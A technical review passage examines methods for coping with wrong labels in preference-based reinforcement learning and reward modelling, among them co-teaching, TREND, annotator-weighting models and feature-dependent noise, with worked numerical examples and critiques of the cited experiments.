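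It is less clear whether human errors are harder to filter than artificial ones. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), three paid workers relabelled each CIFAR-10 training image. Their errors depended strongly on the image and not only on its category. Wei and colleagues compared these errors with artificial ones that matched the workers' average rate of mistaking each category for each other category. Networks memorised the human errors more readily. In the set with the most errors, where about 40% of labels were wrong, networks trained in the ordinary way were 9.0 percentage points less accurate with human errors than with artificial ones.

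Methods that select by small loss were affected much less, with a gap of 2.6 points for a variant of Co-teaching and 0.3 points for DivideMix, which combines selection with other techniques. Errors that depend on the input therefore don't necessarily make small-loss selection fail. These methods probably held up because even the most common confusions, between cars and trucks, affected only 25% to 30% of the images in those categories, so the correct label was still the most frequent one. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) complicates the finding about memorisation. In its experiments on the same images, a larger share of the artificial errors than of the human ones needed little memorisation. But it also found a tight group of deer that people had labelled as horses, and the network had learned that error as if it were a pattern.

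In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a high loss means a wrong label. They split preference data for language models in half, trained a model on each half with DPO and measured its loss on the other half. They repeated this three times and averaged the results. Because no model was tested on labels it had trained on, wrong labels couldn't get a low loss through memorisation, a safeguard that RIME lacks. They then reversed the 40% of labels with the highest losses. This didn't improve the trained model, so they concluded that wrong labels weren't the main reason for the high losses.

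Reversing a group of labels improves the error rate only if more than half of them are wrong. The experiment therefore shows only that most of the high-loss labels were correct, and a sizeable minority could still have been wrong. Gao and colleagues also ran this test on a small dataset known for its quality.

Leaving out the high-loss pairs did help. On a larger dataset, training on only the easier half raised the win rate on a standard benchmark by 9% to 16% over ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to the limits of the models. In a test with three sizes of the same model, the best share of data to keep rose from 64% with 3 billion parameters to 81% with 14 billion. A filter can therefore improve the result even if it is bad at finding errors, so RIME's higher returns alone don't prove that it discards the right labels. With scripted teachers, Cheng and colleagues could count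 the flipped labels among those it drops, but they don't report that count.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. In two widely used datasets, about half of the pairs have quality ratings less than one point apart, so a filter that targets close pairs can remove a large part of the data. The paper instead proposes using DPO on the easy pairs and training the model to imitate the preferred answer on the difficult ones. A reward model for robots has no answer to imitate, but the training program could keep a pair with a suspect label by recording it as a tie. That would suit a pair whose two options are almost equally good. If the label was a mistake on an easy pair, however, the tie would pull a large and correct margin towards zero, and the program can't distinguish these two cases from the loss alone.

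## Checking labels against other models, annotators and demonstrations

RIME can reinforce an early mistake because its reward model selects the labels that it then trains on. Other methods check labels against a second source, such as another model, another person or a demonstration of the task. This helps only if the second source is right where the first is wrong, so most of these methods depend on the two sources making independent errors.

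### How a model entrenches its mistakes

In the earlier example of ten similar pairs, seven labels are correct and three are flipped. Suppose the reward model, after an unlucky start, gives the worse segment a probability of 0.7 of being preferred in all ten pairs. Each flipped label then has a loss of 0.36, and each correct label a loss of 1.20. If the cutoff lies between these values, the program trains on the three flipped labels and discards the seven correct ones. The model then gives the worse segments an even higher probability, which pushes the losses of the correct labels further above the cutoff.

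*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two image classifiers side by side on noisy labels, each with different starting weights. In each small batch, each network selects the labels with the lowest loss, and the other network trains on that selection. Han and colleagues compare this to students who check each other's exam papers because they overlook their own errors.

In the example, suppose model 1 ranks the ten pairs wrongly, as before, and model 2 ranks them correctly, giving the better segment a probability of 0.7. Model 2 then selects the seven correct labels for model 1 to train on, and model 1 selects the three flipped labels for model 2. Each label contradicts the ranking of the model that trains on it and pushes that model's margin with a strength of 0.7. The total push is 4.9 towards the right ranking in model 1 and 2.1 towards the wrong ranking in model 2. Model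 1 therefore reaches the right ranking before model 2 reaches the wrong one, and from then on both select the correct labels. But if both models start out wrong, each selects only flipped labels for the other.

Han and colleagues tested co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of artificial label error. Scattered errors spread a category's mislabeled images evenly across the other nine categories, while paired errors put them all in one other category. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

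| Errors | Ordinary training | One network selects for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% scattered | 76 | 81 | 82 |
| 50% scattered | 49 | 71 | 74 |
| 45% paired | 50 | 58 | 73 |

The second network adds little when the errors are scattered but a lot when they are paired. A preference comparison has only two possible answers, so scattered and paired errors are the same there, and both amount to uniform noise. The gain on paired errors therefore doesn't show that co-teaching handles patterned errors in preference labels. The paired errors in this test also depended only on an image's category, and the correct label was still the most common one in every category.

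Han and colleagues also assume that the error rate is known, and they drop that share of the labels after the first ten passes through the data. A different share can work better. On handwritten digits with 45% paired errors, accuracy was 88% when they dropped 45% of the labels, 98% when they dropped 56%, and 69% when they dropped 68%. When they criticise an earlier method, they write that noisy labels are "evenly spread across the whole space of examples", but a real teacher's noisy labels may not be spread evenly.

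### TREND

Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, brought the idea to preference-based reinforcement learning. Their method builds on PEBBLE, which already has three reward models but only averages their outputs. It works as follows:

1. The policy learns to imitate one to three expert demonstrations, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration for novelty.
2. The agent acts, and the teacher labels the pairs of 50-step segments on which the three reward models disagree most.
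3. In each batch of labels, every reward model computes the loss of each label and selects the 60% with the lowest loss.
4. Model 1 passes its selection to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. Each model trains only on the labels it receives.
5. The policy trains on the learned reward while continuing to imitate the expert.

The imitation loss in steps 1 and 5 is the average squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's action in the same state. In step 5 the policy minimises

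$$L = L_{\text{SAC}} + 4\,L_{\text{imitation}},$$

where $L_{\text{SAC}}$ is the usual loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm. Expert data fill half of each batch at first and a quarter of it after 50,000 steps. (In a copy of the paper on a co-author's website, Huang and colleagues give the selected share as 40% instead of 60%. This is probably the share that the program drops, since their tests of this setting range from 50% to 65%.)

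The experiments covered three simulated robot-arm tasks, with one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. A scripted teacher flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of its labels at random, and each condition was run five times. With 40% of the labels flipped, TREND succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on every task. Huang and colleagues gave RIME and PEBBLE the same demonstrations, and report that TREND still did better by nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer.

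In ablations on Button Press with 40% label errors, PEBBLE alone failed completely. Exchanging labels between models without a demonstration reached a success rate of about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. A demonstration without the exchange prevented total failure but did not produce a good policy. On Hammer, a version in which each model trained on its own selection of labels beat PEBBLE but did worse than the exchange, so most of the basic idea carries over from images to preferences.

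Huang and colleagues also report that, on Hammer, the share of correct labels among those selected rose by 13.3 percentage points at a 20% error rate, 17.6 at 30% and 18.8 at 40%. If the program keeps 60 of every 100 labels, these gains imply the following counts.

| Error rate | Flipped labels removed | Correct labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| 30% | 23 of 30 | 17 of 70 |
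| 40% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 60 |

This is far better than discarding labels at random, which would remove 40% of both the flipped and the correct labels. But 13 flipped labels remain at the highest error rate, and at the lowest, the program discards more correct labels than flipped ones.

The fixed share of 60% is also convenient, because it equals the share of correct labels at the highest error rate tested. When Huang and colleagues varied it between 50% and 65% on Hammer, the results were mostly stable but could get worse at either end. They suggest matching the share to the estimated proportion of correct labels. With a human teacher, someone would first have to estimate that proportion.

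### Three models, one set of labels

The three reward models in TREND differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they see the data. This is enough to make them disagree about labels none of them has learned to predict yet. If each model ranked 20% of the pairs wrongly and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about only 0.8% of pairs. But the models learn from the same teacher. If the teacher usually mislabels pairs where the gripper hides the handle, all three can learn the wrong ranking for those pairs. Each then selects the flipped labels and passes them on, and all three can be wrong about as many as 20% of pairs.

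Randomly flipped labels can't reveal this weakness, but one experiment by Huang and colleagues might. It used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024, as the teacher. On the Drawer Open task, 60.7% of the model's answers were correct, 36.4% were wrong and 2.9% expressed no preference. With these labels, a method without denoising succeeded in about 20% of attempts, or 40% with one demonstration, while TREND succeeded in about 90%. TREND used two demonstrations for this task in the main experiments, and if it also had two here, the extra one accounts for some of the gap.

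The result suggests that the method can tolerate at least some errors that are not random. Huang and colleagues don't report which pairs Gemini got wrong, which matters because mistakes on nearly equal pairs do little harm. On Hammer and Button Press, the error rate was as high as 50%, and both TREND and the baseline performed poorly. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may still not be independent.

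### What a demonstration adds

Demonstrations are the only part of TREND that doesn't come from the teacher's labels. They train the policy directly and change which behaviours the teacher compares, but the reward models are never trained on them. The jump from 40% to 90% on Button Press therefore doesn't show that a demonstration helps find wrong labels. A policy that can already roughly press the button can probably succeed with a worse reward.

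Demonstrations could be used to check labels. If a stretch of the expert's behaviour is paired with a stretch of early, random movement, the expert's behaviour should nearly always be preferred. A teacher or reward model that prefers the random movement is almost certainly wrong. This check could even expose a teacher who errs more than half of the time, which is impossible from labels alone. It would be much less useful for close pairs, such as two competent ways of opening a drawer.

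All of this requires someone who can perform the task, which is realistic when a robot arm has to press a button but not when a one-legged robot has to do a backflip.

### Reward models that vote

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also used a group of models to check preference labels, in this case labels for training language models. Ten reward models were trained on the same preference data from Anthropic, each in a different order, and their predicted margins were averaged for each pair. For about 25% of the pairs, the average contradicted the human label, even though all ten models had trained on that label.

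GPT-4 labeled a separate set of pairs as a check on the ten models' vote. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the models supported that label most strongly, on 54.4% of pairs where their average margin was near zero, and on 16.4% of the 500 pairs where they opposed the label most strongly.

Wang and colleagues next split the training data into ten equal groups by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups made that data useful for training. Gao and colleagues gained nothing by reversing 40% of their labels, perhaps because that larger share included too many correct ones.

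GPT-4's vote is weaker confirmation than it looks, because language models may share preferences that the human annotators lack, such as a preference for longer answers. The reward models and GPT-4 would then both disagree with a correct human label. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4 to clean the validation set for their analysis, so the improvement after reversing labels may partly measure agreement with GPT-4.

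Agreement between people gives a similar estimate of the error rate. Wang and colleagues cite 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If both groups erred equally often and independently, the error rate would be about 25%. Shared mistakes would raise agreement and make the labels look more accurate than they are.

### Weighing annotators by their agreement

If several people label the same pair, the obvious rule is to take the majority. Suppose that Ann errs on 10% of pairs, Ben on 35% and Cara on 40%, all independently. The majority of the three is right 81% of the time, which is worse than Ann alone. A better rule gives more weight to reliable annotators. If Ann picks segment A while Ben and Cara pick B, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is better is

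$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.35 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.35 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.65 \times 0.6} = 0.76.$$

In practice, nobody knows the error rates. The Dawid-Skene model, proposed in 1979, estimates them together with the correct answers. It starts from the majority votes and estimates each annotator's error rate from how often they disagree with the majority. It then uses these rates to recompute the probability of each answer, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The model gives each annotator a separate error rate for each correct answer, but one rate per annotator is enough if the two segments appear in random order.

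It may seem surprising that this works without any known answers. The reason is that reliable annotators agree with others more often. If Ann and Ben have error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ and err independently, the share of pairs on which they agree satisfies

$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (1-2e_A)(1-2e_B).$$

Write $c_{AB}$ for the left-hand side, and likewise for the other two combinations. Multiplying and dividing gives

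$$(1-2e_A)^2 = \frac{c_{AB}\,c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}.$$

Here Ann and Ben agree on 62% of pairs, Ann and Cara on 58%, and Ben and Cara on 53%. The formula recovers Ann's error rate of 10% if we assume she is right more often than not.

Suppose Ben and Cara have the same error rates as before but misread the same instruction, so they often make the same mistake and agree on 80% of pairs. Their agreement with Ann doesn't change.

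| Annotator | True error rate | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if Ben and Cara share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| Ben | 35% | 35% | 3% |
| Cara | 40% | 40% | 18% |

The method now overestimates Ben and Cara's accuracy because they share errors. Its weighted vote always matches Ben's label and is wrong 35% of the time, while a plain majority vote would be wrong about 30% of the time.

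### Crowds of simulated annotators

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) used a weighted vote to train simulated robots. The weights come from the spectral meta-learner, which also assumes independent errors. It computes the covariance between each pair of annotators' answers, which is proportional to the product $(1-2e_A)(1-2e_B)$ above. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix is the list of numbers whose products best match these values, so it gives each annotator a weight roughly proportional to $1-2e$.

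In simulations on Walker, 300 crowds of 7, 11 or 15 annotators had individual error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote made fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, and fewer than the best single annotator in nearly all of them. Its gain over the majority vote was usually between 0 and 4 percentage points, and was larger when the annotators differed more in reliability. For one crowd of 15 with a gain of about 4 points, the weighted vote also produced better agents on Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah. For another crowd, where the two votes were about equally accurate, the difference between the agents was smaller.

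These annotators violate the independence assumption slightly, because they all err more often on close pairs, but the weighted vote still worked. The violation would be more serious if most people got a certain kind of pair wrong, because extra votes would then make a wrong result more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Daniels-Koch and Freedman in which an annotator's reliability depends on the question as well as the person. Such a model could represent someone who judges speed well and balance badly, but it still needs some annotators who judge balance well.

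Every annotator also has to label every pair, so the same number of labels covers fewer pairs. If 15 people with a 30% error rate vote on one pair, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and the result carries 0.7 bits of information by the measure used earlier. The same 15 answers spread over 15 different pairs carry 1.8 bits in total. Repeated labels are therefore an inefficient way to reduce uniform noise, but they show which annotators are unreliable or want something different.

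Chhan and colleagues tested this second use on a one-legged robot. Of 15 simulated annotators, 11 preferred clips with more forward speed and 4 preferred higher jumps. After 25,000 steps of training, the weights separated the two groups, and the minority's weights were negative. After 100,000 steps, the weights no longer separated them, because the agent had learned to do both and clips with more forward speed usually had higher jumps too. Annotators with different goals can therefore give similar labels on one set of clips and conflicting labels on another.

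### Many annotators, one label per pair

Most preference datasets don't have repeated labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) simulates this case with 100 annotators, only one of whom answers any given query. The annotators vary in how randomly they choose, how much they favour the end of a clip, and how often they make mistakes (up to 20% of the time).

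The method limits how much the reward model can learn about each individual state and action, without trying to find out who is reliable. One network maps the state and action to a Gaussian distribution over hidden variables, and a second network turns a sample from that distribution into a reward. A heavy penalty keeps the distribution close to a fixed standard one, which limits how much information it carries about the input and makes it harder for the model to memorise odd labels. When several such models predict the reward, those whose distributions lie further from the standard one get more weight, on the assumption that they have learned something about the input.

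On Walker, PEBBLE scored about 1,000 with an error-free teacher and roughly half that with the 100 annotators. With those annotators, the new method scored almost as high as PEBBLE did with the error-free teacher. On Cheetah, raising the penalty strength from 1 to 10 and then to 100 increased the return from around 200 to 400 and then to nearly 600.

The results also depended on the number of annotators. With only one annotator on Cheetah, both methods did worse than PEBBLE with an error-free teacher. The new method's advantage over PEBBLE was clear with ten annotators and large with a hundred. This would be expected if different annotators' errors partly cancel out, while one annotator's errors form a pattern that the model learns. But almost all of the simulated annotators give extra weight to the end of a clip, and averaging doesn't remove a bias they share. The good results suggest that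 this bias rarely changed their answers on these tasks.

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) places the Gaussian distribution on the reward itself instead of on the hidden variables. Its reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each step. Training keeps every label and fits the labels with the mean rewards and, at a lower weight, with rewards sampled from the predicted distributions. This loss alone would shrink the variance to almost zero, so the method adds a penalty to prevent that.

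A program labeled the pairs in this experiment by matching the robot's movements on the new task to movements on an old one and copying the old preferences. The copied labels were right for 74.9% of pairs on average. The errors depend on which movements the program matched badly, so they are probably less uniform than random flips. Across ten combinations of tasks, agents succeeded in 78.1% of attempts with the distributional reward and 71.2% with an ordinary one. This difference is hard to interpret because some of it comes from a few failed runs. On one version of a door-closing task, agents averaged 72.8% success with the ordinary reward (standard deviation 40.9 points over five runs) and 86.4% with the distributional reward (standard deviation 8.2).

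## Models of errors that depend on what is compared

Most tests of RIME and TREND used a teacher who errs equally often on every pair, but people and language models seem to err more often on particular kinds of pairs. To test denoising methods on such errors, Li and colleagues use a function that sets the scripted teacher's error probability for each pair. They define several versions, each modeling a different reason for mistakes, and describe their work as the first to use feature-dependent noise in preference-based reinforcement learning. B-Pref's stochastic and myopic teachers already err more often on some pairs than on others, so the work mainly adds a general framework and a wider range of errors.

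### The noise function

The noise function $N(A,B)$ is the probability that the teacher reverses the correct label on the pair of segments A and B. Write $P_o(A \succ B)$ for the probability that a reference teacher without this noise picks A. The noisy teacher then picks A with probability

$$P_n(A \succ B) = P_o(A \succ B)\,\big(1 - N(A,B)\big) + P_o(B \succ A)\,N(A,B).$$

Suppose A's return is 2 higher than B's and the teacher reverses 30% of the labels on pairs like this one. A reference teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks A 88% of the time, so the noisy teacher picks A with probability $0.88 \times 0.7 + 0.12 \times 0.3$, or 0.65.

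This is the earlier formula for slips, except that the error probability can differ between pairs. If $N$ has the same value for every pair, the noise is uniform. In the experiments, the reference teacher always picks the segment with the higher return, so $N$ is the chance of a wrong label, and the noisy teacher in the example picks A with probability 0.7.

Li and colleagues leave out ties, so a person who would call two clips equal has to pick one. Their reason is that ties make no difference to training, but a tie pulls the reward model's predicted margin towards zero.

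They also require the noise function to be symmetric, so that $N(A,B) = N(B,A)$. Without this symmetry, the formula's probabilities of picking A and picking B may not add up to 1. Symmetry means that the error probability can't depend on which clip the teacher sees first. Real teachers may violate this assumption, for example by favouring the clip on the left when they are tired.

The experiments compare the types of noise at fixed error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. To reach these rates, the program usually scores all the pairs and flips the labels of those beyond a cutoff. This makes the comparison fair, but a teacher who confuses similar clips then makes as many mistakes when similar clips are rare as when they are common.

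### Clips that look alike

Trajectory similarity noise imitates a person who can't tell two similar clips apart. One version of the formula is

$$N(A,B) = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\lVert A - B \rVert^2}\right),$$

where each segment is one long list of its states and actions. For Cheetah, this list has 1,150 numbers. If two segments differ by 0.1 in every number, the squared distance is 11.5 and the teacher errs 9% of the time. If they differ by 0.05, the teacher errs 35% of the time, and at 0.03 the error probability is 97%.

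The last value is too high for a person who can't see a difference, because that person would guess and be right half the time. A teacher who is wrong on nearly every such pair must be able to tell the clips apart. In practice, Li and colleagues replaced this formula with a distance threshold, which they picked by hand to give the intended error rate. The program probably flips the label of every pair below the threshold, which would make the error probability for those pairs 1.

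Raw distance is also a crude measure of how similar two segments look. Two clips of the same steady walk, half a stride apart, look almost identical to a person, but the distance between them is large because the legs are in opposite positions at every moment. A second version of this noise therefore measures distance between encodings from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a segment into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstruct the segment from that list. The encoding has 128 numbers for Cheetah and 512 for Quadruped, whose segments have 4,500. The encoder learns from behaviour collected in an earlier training run.

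The two versions can select quite different pairs. If the reward changes smoothly with the robot's position, segments with a small raw distance have nearly the same return. The encoder learns to reconstruct the segment, but a detail that hardly affects the reconstruction can strongly affect the reward, so two segments with similar encodings may have very different returns. It is unclear which version is closer to human perception, and Li and colleagues leave the question of how often people make these kinds of errors to future user studies.

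### Movements with large torques

Feature magnitude noise depends on a few features chosen in advance. These are the torques at the robot's joints in the locomotion tasks and the displacements of the gripper in the robot-arm tasks. Li and colleagues argue that large variations in torque make a movement look unstable, so people find it hard to judge. Viewers can't see torque directly in a clip, only the jerky motion it causes.

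Write $\Delta$ for the average torque in segment A minus the average torque in segment B. The noise function is

$$N(A,B) = \sigma\big(\beta \ln(1+|\Delta|)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and the sign is $+1$ if A has the larger torque and $-1$ if B does.

This definition violates the symmetry requirement. With $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta = 3$, the error probability is $\sigma(\ln 4)$, or 0.8. If the program lists the same segments in the opposite order, $\Delta$ is $-3$ and the error probability is 0.2. In general, if one order gives $p$, the other gives $1-p$. If A is the better segment, the formula for the noisy teacher then gives a probability of 0.2 for picking A and 0.2 for picking B, which is impossible because the two must sum to 1.

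The formula could describe a teacher whose errors depend on the order of the clips. If the program lists each pair in random order, this teacher's average error probability is one half for every pair, whatever the torques. The program also caps the number of flips in each batch, which lowers the error rate. Unless the cap favours pairs with a large $\Delta$, the errors would be spread evenly over all pairs, much like uniform noise.

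Leaving out the sign restores symmetry, but the error probability is then 50% when the torques are equal and rises towards 100% as they diverge, so the teacher never does better than chance. In discussing their results, Li and colleagues write that this noise flips labels on pairs with big differences in these features. This suggests that the program may simply rank pairs by the size of the difference. Even then, the definition doesn't quite match the reason given for it, since two equally violent clips should be the hardest to judge but have a difference of zero.

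A better definition might set $\Delta$ to the better clip's torque minus the worse clip's, so that the order of the clips doesn't matter. With $\beta = 1$, this teacher errs 80% of the time when the better clip's torque is higher by 3, and 20% of the time when it is lower by 3. That describes someone who sees the clips clearly but judges them by a different standard, because they dislike violent movement.

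### Pairs that the reward model can't separate

Margin-dependent noise, which Li and colleagues call uncertainty-aware noise, imitates mistakes on close calls. With $\hat G$ for the return predicted by the current reward model, the noise function is

$$N(A,B) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\hat G(A) - \hat G(B)| < c, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The program sets the cutoff $c$ so that the share of pairs below it equals the intended error rate. At a rate of 20%, it flips the labels on the 20% of pairs with the smallest predicted margins.

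It is reasonable to expect errors on similar pairs, but an error probability of 1 is much harsher than human guessing. A person who guesses on a fifth of the pairs has an error rate of only 10%, and would have to guess on 40% of the pairs to reach 20%. Guessing also affects the reward model differently from flipping every label. Suppose the model predicts a margin of zero on ten similar pairs, so that each label pushes the margin with a strength of 0.5. If a person guesses, five labels push each way on average and cancel out. If the program flips all ten labels, they push towards the wrong ranking with a total strength of 5.

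The definition also uses the predicted margin instead of the true one. No human teacher sees the reward model's predictions, so this imitates a person only if the pairs difficult for the model are also difficult for people. Li and colleagues assume they often are. This seems least likely early in training, when the reward model has learned almost nothing. It might predict a margin of 0.1 between a steady walk and a fall when the true margin is 10. A person would see the difference at once, but margin-dependent noise may flip the label every time.

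Because the reward model keeps changing, the same two segments can get a correct label in one round and a flipped label in the next. The cutoff also depends on the other pairs in the batch. The error probability therefore depends on more than the two segments, which the general definition does not allow. Using the true margin, as B-Pref's stochastic teacher does, would avoid this problem.

Hybrid noise combines closeness in the reward model's view with one of the other features:

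$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{feature score} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{uncertainty score}.$$

The feature score can measure either the similarity of the two segments or their difference in torque. Combining it with uncertainty represents a teacher who is most likely to err when a pair is hard for more than one reason. Suppose pair A scores 0.9 for torque difference and 0.3 for uncertainty, and pair B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the total scores are 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B, so the program flips B's label first. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the totals are 0.84 and 0.53, so it flips A's label first.

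Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 throughout for the similarity hybrids. For the torque hybrid, they tried several values and report an "optimum" for each task and error rate. On Cheetah, the optimum ranges from 0.9 at an error rate of 10% to 0.1 at 40%. It appears to be the value that does the most damage. If so, the torque hybrid is partly an attack that the experimenters tuned separately for each condition, rather than a model of one kind of teacher.

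### Errors that RIME is least likely to catch

Adversarial noise doesn't imitate a person at all. It flips the labels that RIME is least likely to notice, which requires access to both the hidden reward and the current reward model. For each pair, the program calculates how far the reward model's prediction is from the wrong answer, and flips the label if the distance is small enough. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. RIME uses the same measure, and for a label that names a single winner it equals the cross-entropy loss. (Li and colleagues print the two distributions in the opposite order, which would make the divergence infinite for a label that is certain. They presumably used the order that matches RIME.)

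The following invented batch of five pairs shows how the types differ. Each type flips one label, for an error rate of 20%. The ranking for magnitude noise uses the size of the torque difference. A negative predicted margin means the reward model scores the worse segment higher. The last column gives the loss that the flipped label would have.

| Pair | Raw distance | Torque difference | Predicted margin for the better segment | Noise that flips this label | Loss if flipped |
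|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical steps | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Similarity (raw distance) | 1.04 |
| A calm walk and a violent run | 9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | Magnitude | 1.70 |
| The same gait, half a stride apart | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Margin-dependent | 0.74 |
| A walk and a hop | 7 | 1.0 | −1.2 | Adversarial | 0.26 |
| A walk and a fall | 10 | 1.5 | 4.0 | None of these | 4.02 |

RIME's cutoff reached 0.972 on Walker. At that cutoff, RIME would exclude the flipped labels on the first two pairs but train on the flipped labels from margin-dependent and adversarial noise. A correct label on the walk and the hop would have a loss of 1.46, so RIME would exclude it, even though it could help fix the wrong ranking.

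Adversarial and margin-dependent noise become more alike as the reward model improves. Once the model ranks every pair correctly, flipped labels have the lowest loss on the pairs with the smallest predicted margins, so both types of noise flip the same pairs. They differ most when the model still ranks many pairs wrongly, because adversarial noise then flips labels to match the model's most confident errors.

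### A language model's own mistakes

When a vision-language model is the teacher, no formula specifies the label noise, and experimenters measure it afterwards by comparing the model's answers with the hidden reward. Li and colleagues expect such a model's answers to depend on whatever is most noticeable in the image, which may not be what matters for the task.

The model compares two single images in two steps. It first describes both images and any difference between them that matters for the goal. It then receives only this description and names the better image, or replies that it is unsure or sees no difference. In either of the last two cases, the program drops the pair. Because the second step doesn't include the images, it can't correct a mistake in the description. In one example from the football task, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view and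 so preferred the wrong image.

These mistakes come from a real teacher, so the experimenter doesn't have to argue that they are realistic. But the experimenter can't control how often or where they occur, and can only infer the noise function from the answers. The noise function may also be asymmetric, since a model that tends to choose the first image would make different mistakes if the images were swapped.

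### When such errors can be corrected

The concept of feature-dependent noise comes from research on image classification, where it is usually called instance-dependent noise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes a statistical test of the labels in Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from shopping websites. The test rejected the assumption that the errors are independent of the picture. According to the survey, methods that select labels don't rely on this assumption, but they can still perform considerably worse when it fails, because correct and wrong labels become harder to tell apart.

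*Part-dependent Label Noise* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains why the general problem has no solution. If every image can have its own error probabilities, many combinations of true labels and errors produce the same noisy labels. For preferences, the noisy-teacher formula has the same ambiguity. If teachers pick A over B in 65% of comparisons, the margin could be 0.62 with no errors or 1.95 with an error probability of 30%. Knowing that the error probability is below one half does not remove this ambiguity, so a method needs a further assumption about where the errors fall.

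Xia and colleagues assume that an image is a weighted mixture of a few parts, each with its own error probabilities, and that the image's error probabilities are the average of those of its parts, using the same weights. For preferences, suppose a teacher errs on 5% of comparisons of speed and 40% of comparisons of steadiness. A pair that depends equally on both would have an error probability of 22.5%. A few such error rates, combined with each pair's weights, would therefore describe the errors on every pair.

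Xia and colleagues estimate these numbers using anchor points, which are images that almost certainly belong to a known category. Any disagreement in an anchor point's labels must come from errors. The method needs at least as many anchor points in each category as there are parts, though it can also estimate the anchor points from the noisy data. On CIFAR-10 with 50% errors, they report an accuracy almost 10% higher than that of earlier methods.

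For preferences, the same obvious pairs that can expose slips would also serve as anchor points. They could reveal a teacher who misjudges steadiness even in clear cases, but not one who errs only when the two options are close.

In *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) assume that the true label partly determines the input, as the number on a house partly determines what a photograph of it looks like. The pictures then tend to form groups by digit even without labels, and the noisy labels are needed mainly to name the groups. The method trains a generative model of both the pictures and the labelling errors, and uses co-teaching to find reliable labels. Yao and colleagues claim only that this "encourages" the errors to be identifiable, which is weaker than a guarantee.

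This assumption fits preference labels poorly. The agent first produces two segments, and their content determines which is better. Unlabelled segments may still fall into groups, such as walking and lying on the ground, but these groups don't show which of two similar walks is better.

A stronger guarantee comes from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*. Write $\eta$ for the probability that the true label is 1, which for preferences is the Bradley-Terry probability that A is better. Errors can have any probability when $\eta$ is close to one half. Once $\eta$ is at least $\frac12 + t_0$, for some fixed $t_0$ between 0 and $\frac12$, the error probability must satisfy

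$$N \le c_1\,(1-\eta)^{1+c_2}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, with the same rule in mirror image when $\eta$ is low. For example, let $t_0 = 0.3$ and both constants be 1. The teacher can then make any number of errors at margins below 1.39, but at most 1.4% at a margin of 2 and 0.03% at a margin of 4.

Their algorithm trains a network on the noisy labels and reverses only the labels that the network's predictions contradict with very high confidence. It retrains the network on the corrected labels and repeats the reversal and retraining until no label changes, then lowers the confidence threshold slightly and continues. Corrections therefore spread from easy cases to difficult ones. This resembles RIME's reversal step, but RIME keeps the threshold for reversals fixed and leaves out uncertain labels.

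Zhang and colleagues prove that the final network agrees with the best possible classifier on all but a small share of inputs. The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect training, and inputs spread over every level of difficulty. It also assumes that the network's error on a given input depends only on wrong labels for inputs that are at least as easy, plus a small constant. The theorem can therefore cover close calls whose labels are more likely to be wrong than right, because the network is supposed to learn the right answers there from clearer cases. A reward model with 1,000 labels and an agent that keeps changing its behaviour is far from meeting these conditions. The theorem also covers only which answer is more likely, while an agent may also need the size of the margin.

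Ordinary slips made at a constant rate don't satisfy the condition either. An error rate of 10% exceeds the bound once $\eta$ is close enough to 1, and the proof requires inputs with such $\eta$ to exist, although Zhang and colleagues write that their definition covers noise that is independent of the input. Of the types Li and colleagues define, similarity noise fits the condition if similar clips have similar returns, but not if a small visual difference separates a goal from a miss. Margin-dependent noise would fit if it used the true margin. Magnitude noise generally violates the bound because it can flip a label however wide the margin is.

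Even when the errors fit the condition, the gain in accuracy depended on how many labels were wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested three such error patterns on CIFAR-10. With 35% of the labels wrong, their method was nearly 5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training, while a later variant of co-teaching gained between 0.7 and 1.9 points. With 70% wrong, their method gained less than 2 points, and the co-teaching variant did slightly worse than ordinary training.

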